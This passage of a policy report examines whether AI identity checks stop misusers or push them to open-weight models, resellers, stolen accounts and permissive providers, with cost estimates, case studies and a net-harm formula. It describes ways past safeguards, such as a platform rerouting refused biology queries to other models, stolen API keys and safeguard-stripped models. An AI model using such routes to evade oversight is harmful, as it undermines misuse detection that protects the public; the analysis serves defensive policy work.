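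Misusers may also pass the check under their own identity. There seem to be no public figures on how often this happens, but schemes that ask for more than a name have also been abused. In February, Anthropic said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations, and it tightened verification for all three. One attraction is Anthropic's startup credits, which range from $25,000 to $100,000, according to Okta, and would justify considerable effort on a false application.

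A misuser who verifies in his own name at least leaves investigators a lead and has a harder time escaping a ban. If he uses a stand-in instead, the lead points to someone who took a small payment and may know nothing about the scam. Qian warns that this person could face the legal consequences, and that criminals could reuse the same face to open fraudulent bank accounts.

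## How well could open-weight models and unchecked providers replace a checked model?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to show a passport or find someone else to pass the check. For romance scams, such a model is probably already a good replacement for a checked one. For hacking, the best open-weight models of late 2026 are roughly as capable as the best closed models were four to seven months earlier. Someone who switches to a closed model from another company that doesn't check identity may lose no capability.

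### How many months behind

Open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). The estimate uses a capability score that Epoch AI, a research group, calculates from the results of many tests. For each day in that period, Edwards and Emberson took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. The lag is the time between that date and the day being measured.

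"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When they required its score to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi was therefore at least five months behind by the strict standard, though the two may count as level by the generous one because their margins of error overlap widely.

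Government institutes use a simpler method, which is to find an older closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and compare their release dates. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Its American counterpart, CAISI, did it for both hacking and general ability in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Three estimates are more recent. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch score for hacking alone. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from new simulated networks.

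| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May | Best available, January to May | General | 4 months, or 6 by the strict standard |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
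| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 4 months to its launch, 5 to its download |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for. CAISI saw something similar with GLM-5.2. The model's developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished CAISI test. Short lag estimates based on public tests may therefore be too low.

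Edwards and Emberson also warn that the true gap may be wider because leading companies hold back some of their best models. That matters less for identity checks, because they can only displace misusers from models that companies sell.

### Hacking, biology and fraud

AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and on the network attack it matched one released almost seven months before it. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

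A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability, because closed models improved so fast in spring 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's next model in July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so for about 20 flaws.

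The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of that gap. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before publishing the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). AISI still found the model comparable to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

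A model that lags behind the most capable ones can still be good enough for many attacks. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 the security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack was triggered by a single click and cost roughly $1,000 to develop.

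These comparisons also leave out refusals. The institutes test closed models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure full ability, but ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards almost never completed the most dangerous requests. A hacker without trusted access may therefore get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses, in which case the lag overstates what he would lose by leaving.

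Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the lag for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. These scores are too high to distinguish the models well, and multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to laboratory work.

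An older experiment gives more direct evidence. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes an attempt to make OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The result was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level for biology. Today's open-weight models are far more capable than gpt-oss, so this finding is mostly of historical interest. Developers might also deliberately keep open-weight models less capable than closed ones in biology. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that filtering the training data can greatly reduce what a model knows about biological threats, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. They are less sure that filtering can work for hacking,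 because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

The institutes' lag estimates don't cover persuasion or fraud, so the lag in general ability is the nearest substitute. It probably overstates how much the scammer loses by using an older model. Newer models haven't made his victims harder to fool, and a model that wrote convincing love letters last year can still write them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 Epoch finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If that pattern has held, the scammer can run something close to the best model of late 2025 on a gaming computer.

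### What a misuser gains and pays

A scammer who runs a model on his own machine has no account for a company to watch or ban, and no reseller can read his victims' names. He can also remove the model's safeguards, or use a copy from which someone else has removed them.

The cost of running an open-weight model depends on which one a hacker needs. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. The Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten of them. Allowing for working memory, the hacker would want about 16, or two standard servers. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, they would cost $48 an hour, or about $34,600 for a month of continuous use. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the newer model in the three-trillion-parameter class, so it probably needs similar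 hardware.

A checked model is much cheaper for occasional use. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 using Claude Opus 4.6. If an attempt took ten hours on the hacker's rented chips, he would spend $480. To get below $85 per attempt, he would have to keep the chips busy, for instance by running six attempts at once for $80 each. Self-hosting a frontier-sized model therefore suits a criminal group with a steady workload more than a lone beginner.

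Paying someone else to host an open-weight model is cheaper than either. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, the same attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress. But the hacker then has an account again, and the host can see his requests. Renting chips also requires an account with a cloud company, which may ask for a payment card and a name.

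Models are quickly getting cheaper to run. Gomes cites an estimate that the price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hobbyists and small firms also publish compressed versions of large models that run on cheaper machines, usually with some loss of quality.

Skill is a smaller barrier than it looks, except with the largest models. Splitting a huge model across two servers takes expertise, but a scammer using a small model needs only a free desktop program and perhaps an afternoon. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also points out that one person's modified copy can reach many users, so most of them never need to know how to make it.

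### Providers that don't ask

The closest substitute for a checked model is another company's closed model. In spring 2026, four American companies had models within about three points of each other on Epoch's score: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (158.2), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (156.3), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (156.2) and Meta's Muse Spark (155.1). The margins of error are wider than those differences. If one of the four asked for no documents, a person turned away by another could switch to it without settling for a model that is months behind. The new company could still refuse requests, monitor use and ban the account, so switching is less harmful than running an open-weight model on a personal computer.

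Companies that host open-weight models are harder to cover with identity checks. A developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence lets almost anyone sell access to the model, and each host decides what to ask its customers. Closed developers have some power over a gateway such as b.ai because they can cut it off, as OpenAI may do under its new approval rule, but Z.ai or Moonshot can't cut off a host that already has the model files.

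A host that doesn't check identity can still keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. It is unclear how many do, and someone planning misuse can't easily find out beforehand whether a particular host does. They may prefer a host abroad, expecting it to ignore police in their own country.

An identity rule for downloads would be easy to get around, because it can't reach later copies and many people don't get models from the original developer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' work, had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. An identity check on DeepSeek's own downloads would not have covered people who used a repackaged copy.

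Licences have the same weakness. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although Meta's licence forbade it. Knowing who downloaded the first copy might help an investigator, but it would not stop someone else who obtained the model from that person.

Developers have more control before they publish the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. Until the weights are released, the model is closed, and its developer could check users as any other closed-model developer could. Governments have put little pressure on developers to do so. The White House's voluntary framework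 reviews some closed models for hacking risk but reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### Which models offenders use

Offenders use both open-weight models and unchecked providers, but nobody knows in what proportions. The clearest evidence for open-weight models comes from image generation. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Those offenders don't need a frontier model, and they have strong reasons to avoid a company that monitors its users. They may be the best example of offenders turning to a free, private substitute that is good enough for their purpose.

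Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that identified versions of open-weight text models adapted for malicious tasks. They also report that thousands of open-weight text models have had their safeguards deliberately disabled. This is evidence that such models are available, but some of the people who download them are researchers, or writers tired of refusals, and download counts can't distinguish them from criminals.

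Criminal chatbots sold under their own brand names are harder still to classify. The seller may be running an adapted open-weight model or passing requests to a closed one through a borrowed account, and several brands might depend on the same model. Academics who bought "GPT-5" from resellers sometimes got a small Chinese model instead, and there is no reason to think criminals are deceived less often.

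The best-known case of AI hacking suggests that attackers had reason to prefer a closed model to an open-weight one. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts how Anthropic reported the first large-scale espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI in autumn 2025. The spies used Claude, although they could have downloaded an open-weight model and avoided detection by Anthropic. Presumably they thought the better model was worth the risk. Open-weight models have improved so much in the year since that a similar group might choose differently today.

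The published cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic can detect misuse of Claude but not of a model on a spy's own server, so its reports will always feature Claude. Researchers who search model-sharing sites will always find open-weight models. Victims can't fill the gap, because they have no way to tell which model wrote a fraudulent letter. The cases show that a channel for misuse exists, but not how much of the misuse goes through it or whether an identity check changed that share.

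### The Open-Weight Paradox

Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to AI makes the risk harder to manage without reducing it much. A few companies and countries control the computing power behind the best models. When they restrict access, Gomes argues, people still want AI, so they turn to unapproved tools, foreign clouds and providers outside Western regulation. Authorities then see less of what people do with AI.

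His evidence that displacement already happens is mostly not about access to AI models. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This proves that some buyers got round the export controls, but not how many others the controls stopped, and assessing displacement requires knowing both. Buyers of data-centre chips also have far more money and patience than the typical fraudster.

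The workplace evidence comes from a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That figure doesn't separate suspicion from evidence. The employees also mostly want to finish their work, so they are more like the Chinese programmers who buy resold Claude than like the scammer. Gomes's third piece of evidence, the growth of Hugging Face to more than two million models, would probably have happened without any restrictions.

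The conclusion may still be right. Most of the viewing that American age-verification laws affected continued in some form, and an open-weight model is easier to obtain than a smuggled chip. But Gomes argues against restriction that offers no supervised alternative, and an identity check offers one, because users can show a passport and keep their access. Gomes expects restriction with such an alternative to keep more activity where someone can audit it, though some people who want to evade oversight would still leave. With identity checks, those people include most of the misusers, so a company could keep nearly all its honest customers and still lose the ability to monitor the people it is most concerned about.

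One reply draws on AISI's idea that the lag is time to prepare. Suppose closed models become able to find a new kind of software flaw in January, and open-weight models follow in June. An identity check can make misusers wait up to five months for that ability, while software companies use the closed models to find and repair the same flaws. This delay recurs with each new ability as long as closed models keep improving.

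A five-month delay helps a lot if defenders use it, but much less if they leave repairs unfinished, as the Firefox attacks show. The delay also helps more against software attacks than against scams, because a company can repair its software before attackers get the model, but there is no equivalent way to prepare a lonely person who wants to believe a fraudulent letter.

### Learning from a checked model

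Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the delay before open-weight models catch up with checked ones. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's skill, and its developer doesn't have to discover how to create that skill. If the developer then publishes the weights, a misuser can benefit from a checked model without ever using it.

Identity checks could therefore affect people who never go through one. The Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude depended on thousands of fraudulent accounts. If checks had made those accounts scarce, the developers' models might have improved more slowly, and everyone who later downloaded their open-weight models would have had a slightly worse substitute. A company that counts only the misusers it turned away would miss this benefit. The size of the benefit is unknown, because the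 same developers also do capable research of their own.

Distillation can copy only what the stronger model outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at hacking. One plausible reason is that closed models refuse many hacking requests, leaving few good answers to learn from. If so, refusals slow the development of hacking skills in substitute models as well as slowing direct misuse. The effect did not last long for Moonshot, whose next model matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks about three months after Kimi K3's launch.

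## Which misusers would give up, and which would move?

People who misuse AI on a whim would mostly give up if a company asked for their passport, while people who do it for a living or for a government would mostly find another way to get access. Casual misusers probably far outnumber professionals but do much less harm. A check could therefore stop most misusers but barely reduce the harm.

The best evidence comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. These reports describe what people did after a ban, a refusal or a regional block, but hardly ever what they did after being asked for a passport, so we can only infer how they would respond to identity checks. The companies also pick notable cases, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), so the reports cover persistent actors more than people who tried something once and left.

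| Group | What AI adds | Capability needed | Persistence | Likeliest refuge | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious or impulsive individuals | Skills they lack | Low to moderate | Low | A chatbot that doesn't check | Inference |
| Makers of sexual deepfakes | Speed and realism | Low | Mixed | Open-weight image models | One case, otherwise inference |
| Fraud crews | Translation, fake personas, volume | Low | High | Resellers or small open-weight models | Several cases; refuge partly inferred |
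| Influence operations | Cheap text in many languages | Low | High while someone pays | Open-weight models on their own machines | Several cases |
| Skilled cybercriminals | Labour and speed | Moderate to high | High | Stolen accounts | Several cases |
| States or groups seeking mass-casualty weapons | Research labour for states, expertise for small groups | High | Very high | Resellers and local models for states; little for small groups | A few ambiguous cases, otherwise inference |

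### Curious and impulsive individuals

AI helps people most when they could do little without it. A teenager who wants to break into his school's network may need a model to choose the tools, write the commands and explain each error. Almost any recent model that doesn't refuse would probably be good enough, since he would be exploiting well-known flaws.

He would also be easy to deter. A passport request might be enough because, like the British advertisements warning people against hiring someone to carry out cyberattacks, it could make him think twice, in this case by reminding him that his name will be on the account. He might try a second chatbot, but he has little reason to deal with a reseller or set up his own model. Most people like him would probably drop the idea, because nothing depended on it.

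Someone working alone can still be a serious misuser, though. In spring 2026 a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets, and the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist also built a search engine from tens of millions of stolen records to look up people linked to a political movement by name. The whole campaign lasted a month and used stolen API keys, the codes that software uses to log in to an AI service. Because the hacktivist never opened an account, a passport request would hardly have affected them.

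### Makers of sexual deepfakes

Faking a sexual image of a real person used to take editing skill and patience. AI removes the need for both, even when it isn't a frontier model. People committed to making deepfakes of adults can probably switch, with almost no loss, to the open-weight image generators that makers of synthetic child sexual abuse material already favour. Someone acting on impulse against a classmate is less likely to install one, and might instead edit a photograph by hand, spread a rumour or do nothing.

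The documented case is odd because the offenders used a closed model despite these alternatives. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network that collected customers' login details from public websites, broke into their AI accounts and resold the access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. The buyers made thousands of images that violated the rules, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* (2025). They presumably found the service easier to use or preferred its images. An identity check at sign-up would not have stopped them, because the accounts belonged to real customers who could have passed it.

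After Microsoft sued the network and seized one of its websites, and a court unsealed the filings, members speculated about who had been identified. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Microsoft calls this a powerful deterrent. The messages show that members feared being named, but they don't show that the members stopped misusing the models.

### Fraud crews

Fraud schemes are the fastest-growing area of organised crime, according to Europol's 2026 assessment, which ASIS International quotes. Much of what AI adds to them is fairly simple. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a crew, probably in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency and was likely defrauding hundreds of Indonesian men a month. The crew used ChatGPT to write advertisements and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. A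 second crew posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to fraud, and used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages. A small open-weight model could do most of this work.

A group can also go back to working by hand, but only on a smaller scale. In April 2026 a Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Someone typing one message a minute for eight hours would send 480 a day, so replacing Claude would take about 350 people working every day. The studio got access through resellers and already used other companies' models for smaller jobs, so it would probably have changed suppliers before hiring that many typists.

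Some crews, however, have plenty of labour. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network whose users discussed workers' debts, detention and escape attempts, which suggests that the network was holding people by force. It could make them write the messages, and presumably also make them pass identity checks, because each has a genuine face and many have a passport. Such a crew might pass a check more easily than an honest user with a blurry photograph.

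The same network ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams at once. If a check made one scheme less profitable, the network could put more effort into the others. Criminologists would also expect some crews to choose easier victims. A crew that lost its translator might look for people who speak its workers' languages, or for people who have already fallen for a scam, as the false lawyers did. Europol reports that criminals sell stolen data to others, who target the same victims again. This displacement could leave total losses unchanged but concentrate them on the people least able to bear them.

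The lone romance scammer has fewer options than a crew, so he is likelier to go back to writing by hand or to quit.

### Influence operations

In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the politician who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also described a wider programme with hundreds of staff and locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. A passport check would presumably not have stopped the campaign either.

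The campaign did little harm in its new channel, but it would probably have done little with ChatGPT's help either. OpenAI found that the campaign's YouTube videos had single-digit view counts and that most of its other posts got no response. In a separate Russian operation, some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, apparently because some accounts that posted them were more popular. Audiences are scarce, and an identity check on a model doesn't affect who has one. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material, including a radio station in the Central African Republic. Google reported in May 2026 that AI had not given influence operations any breakthrough capabilities.

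Private firms that sell influence may be less persistent than governments, since they only need to earn a profit. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. If AI became harder to get, such a firm could return to ordinary advertising. But it may not need to, because a registered company with a real director should be able to pass identity and business checks.

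### Skilled cybercriminals

Experienced criminals mainly gain speed and extra labour from AI. In the intrusions that Anthropic describes, the attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and none of the intrusions depended on a completely new technique. But the attackers handled many victims at once, and one went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. For much of this work, an open-weight model a few months behind the best would be good enough. Finding flaws that a software's maker doesn't know about takes a more capable model. In May 2026 Google reported the first attacker it had seen with an exploit for such a flaw, known as a zero-day exploit, that it believes was developed with AI.

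These criminals already steal credentials, so they would most likely switch to stolen accounts. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took AI keys from companies they broke into and used the keys to run further attacks, in one case for about three weeks. A Russian-speaking criminal built fake verification pages that passed victims' details to a real identity check. When a victim completed the check, the criminal captured the verified session. This trick hasn't been linked to AI accounts specifically, but it could presumably work on them too.

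The same criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Persistent misusers may not get into a model that a company gives to very few customers, even though they get into models that thousands use.

Criminals who lost every AI channel could return to older methods, which many of them know well. But Anthropic argues that AI makes previously marginal targets worth attacking, so criminals without it would probably leave some small organisations alone and concentrate on rich or badly defended targets. Law enforcement has had a similar effect on criminal marketplaces. When police close one, its users move to others, which no longer have time to grow large, according to *Europol*, Piracy Monitor's summary of Europol's 2026 assessment.

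### States and groups seeking mass-casualty weapons

A state weapons programme already has scientists and laboratories, so AI mostly saves it time. A small group may lack the expertise altogether, and a capable model might supply some of it. The five biological cases Anthropic describes all involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. The cases are evidence of how determined researchers respond to restrictions, but how a terrorist group would respond has to be inferred.

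In May 2026 Anthropic's automatic filter blocked a grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers, some with military ties, in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the platform's connections. The operator returned within days through new accounts (tactical displacement), then modified the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models (spatial displacement).

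A second researcher, who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, moved to weaker models because Anthropic's filters blocked the work on its stronger ones. The researcher spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that they gave mostly clerical help. The company was assessing its own safeguards, but the judgement is plausible given how limited those models are. The restriction therefore reduced what AI contributed, even though it didn't make the researcher give up.

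Weapons developers may also keep what they gained before losing access. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and test-fired the rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude.

A small group that couldn't get expert help to start a pandemic might turn to guns or explosives, much as some terrorists turned from hijacking to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors. Its attacks would probably kill far fewer people than a pandemic could.

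### A formula for net harm

Let b be the share of misuse that a check blocks, m the share of blocked misuse that moves elsewhere, and r the harm that this misuse does in its new channel relative to the harm it did before. If total harm was originally 1, the misuse that the check misses still does 1 − b, and the misuse that moves does b × m × r. Total harm therefore falls by:

b(1 − mr)

Suppose the check blocks half of all misuse (b = 0.5) and 60% of the blocked misuse moves elsewhere (m = 0.6). If the misuse that moves does half as much harm as before (r = 0.5), total harm falls by 0.5 × (1 − 0.3), or 35%. If it does twice as much harm as before (r = 2), the reduction is 0.5 × (1 − 1.2), or −0.1, so total harm rises by 10%.

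A check reduces harm if m times r is below 1 and increases it if the product is above 1, and blocking more misuse makes either effect larger. Since m can't exceed 1, harm can rise only if r is above 1.

Misusers who carry on without AI count as having moved. Suppose half of a fraud crew's blocked work goes through a reseller and does as much harm as before, 30% continues by hand and does a fifth as much, and 20% stops. Then mr is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56, so the check removes 44% of the harm the blocked work would have done.

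An offender's second choice is usually worse for him than his first, but r measures harm to other people, and it could exceed 1 for several reasons:

- The new model may refuse less. Misusers choose alternatives partly for this. Z.ai gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker.
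- Nobody may be watching, so a scheme that a company would have ended after a month can run for a year.
- A misuser who has rented servers or learned to run his own model may use it more, to recover the cost.
- The new supplier may teach him. The network that Microsoft sued gave its customers detailed instructions along with the stolen access.
- He may switch to a worse offence.

These are reasons to expect r to be above 1 in some cases, but no one seems to have measured it for any group. The bird flu researcher's move suggests that r can also be well below 1.

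### How an average hides the result

In an example where all the numbers are invented, 900 amateurs and 100 professionals use a model for hacking. Each amateur does one unit of harm a year, and each professional does 100. An identity check blocks 80% of the amateurs, and a fifth of those blocked move to a weaker service, where they do half as much harm as before. The check blocks only 30% of the professionals, because most of them use other people's accounts, and 90% of those blocked move to a more permissive service, where they do 10% more harm than before.

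| | Amateurs | Professionals | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share blocked (b) | 0.8 | 0.3 | |
| Share of those who move (m) | 0.2 | 0.9 | |
| Relative harm after moving (r) | 0.5 | 1.1 | |
| People who give up | 576 | 3 | 579 |
| Harm before | 900 | 10,000 | 10,900 |
| Harm after | 252 | 9,970 | 10,222 |
| Change in harm | −72% | −0.3% | −6% |

The check makes 58% of the misusers give up but reduces harm by only 6%. If we average over people, b is 0.75, m is about 0.23 and r is about 0.59, and the formula wrongly predicts that harm will fall by 65%. The formula is sound, but its shares have to be shares of harm, and companies can count accounts much more easily than they can measure harm.

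The result is sensitive to what the professionals do. If r for them were 1.5 instead of 1.1, total harm would rise by about 4%, even though the same 579 people would still give up.

Real misusers also vary a lot in how dangerous they are. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Blockchain.News' *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* reports that Anthropic rated 33% of the banned accounts as medium or high risk in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. A check that removed only the low-risk accounts would have removed two-thirds of the accounts in the first half, but none of the more dangerous ones. The increase may mean that attackers became more capable, or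 that Anthropic got better at finding the serious ones.

### When one success would be catastrophic

Preventing many small frauds can make up for missing a large one because the losses add up, but no number of prevented scams would make up for an engineered pandemic. For weapons that could cause such a disaster, the important measure is the chance that anyone succeeds, which may depend almost entirely on the most capable group of misusers.

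Suppose ten groups want to build such a weapon with a model's help. Nine are incompetent, with a 0.1% chance each of succeeding in a given year, and the tenth has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 5.9%. A check that makes all nine incompetent groups give up removes 90% of the misusers but still leaves a 5% chance that the weapon is built. If the check instead has no effect on the nine but forces the capable group onto a weaker model, cutting its chance of success to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 1.9%, even though no group has given up.

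Displacement is therefore a weaker objection to identity checks for these weapons than for fraud, as long as the alternatives are much less capable. In the formula, r becomes the group's chance of success in the new channel relative to its chance in the old one. If r is low, the checks prevent most of the expected harm even if everyone moves. If an open-weight model or a competitor's service can give the same help, the argument fails, and blocking the group achieves little except perhaps a delay.

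A company can introduce a check against fraud, measure the effect on losses and adjust the check. It can't wait for a pandemic to estimate r, so it has to rely on tests of what the alternatives can do and assume that the most capable group will find the best of them. Checking passports would reveal little, since the scientists in Anthropic's cases had real jobs at real institutions. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

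## Has displacement after an AI identity check been measured?

No published study seems to have compared misuse of an AI company's models, and of the alternatives to them, before and after the company began checking identity. The closest evidence comes from a national ban on ChatGPT, the closure of a deepfake forum and tighter rules at a site for sharing image models. People adapted in all three cases, but none of these measures let users stay by proving who they were.

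### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied the effect on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared the change in Italian users' output with the change among Austrian and French users over the same days, so that a slow week in all three countries would not be mistaken for an effect of the ban.

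Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profiles were about half as likely as expected to release new software in the first two working days. Over the next three working days measured, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Meanwhile, Italian searches for VPNs jumped, and use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entrances to an anonymity network, averaged about 9% above the level that Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated from trends in other EU countries.

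They conclude that users quickly found ways round the ban. That is plausible, but they did not observe anyone getting back into ChatGPT, and some programmers may have gone back to working without it. The evidence of disruption is also weak, because three other measures of activity showed no significant fall and programmers who listed no organisation seemed unaffected. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper on the ban, also relied on data on searches and Tor use because daily figures for VPN use were unavailable.

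*Beyond Code* (2025) tested whether Italian programmers switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, during Italy's ChatGPT ban. This report would count such switching as spatial displacement. If many had switched, the ban should have hurt less in the projects that Copilot covered. The effects were similar in projects it didn't cover, so large-scale switching seems unlikely. But ChatGPT had no comparable general-purpose rival then, whereas today's leading models have several.

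The ban is weak evidence of how misusers would respond to an identity check. A VPN doesn't get a user past a passport request, and most of these programmers had no reason to hide their names from OpenAI.

### Deepfake forums and image models

The best evidence about people who cause harm comes from sexual deepfakes. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, announced it was closing.

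Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other forums for 48 weeks around these events. They used each forum's other pornography sections to estimate how much deepfake activity it would have had without the events (a method called synthetic control). Posts and requests stayed at or above the estimates on all three forums. They conclude that the activity moved elsewhere instead of declining.

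They didn't measure how much activity disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so they can't say what share of it moved. Some of the rise in posting would probably have happened anyway. Posting on one of the three forums had started to rise before either event, and AI image tools were improving throughout the period, which would increase deepfake posts much more than posts in ordinary pornography sections.

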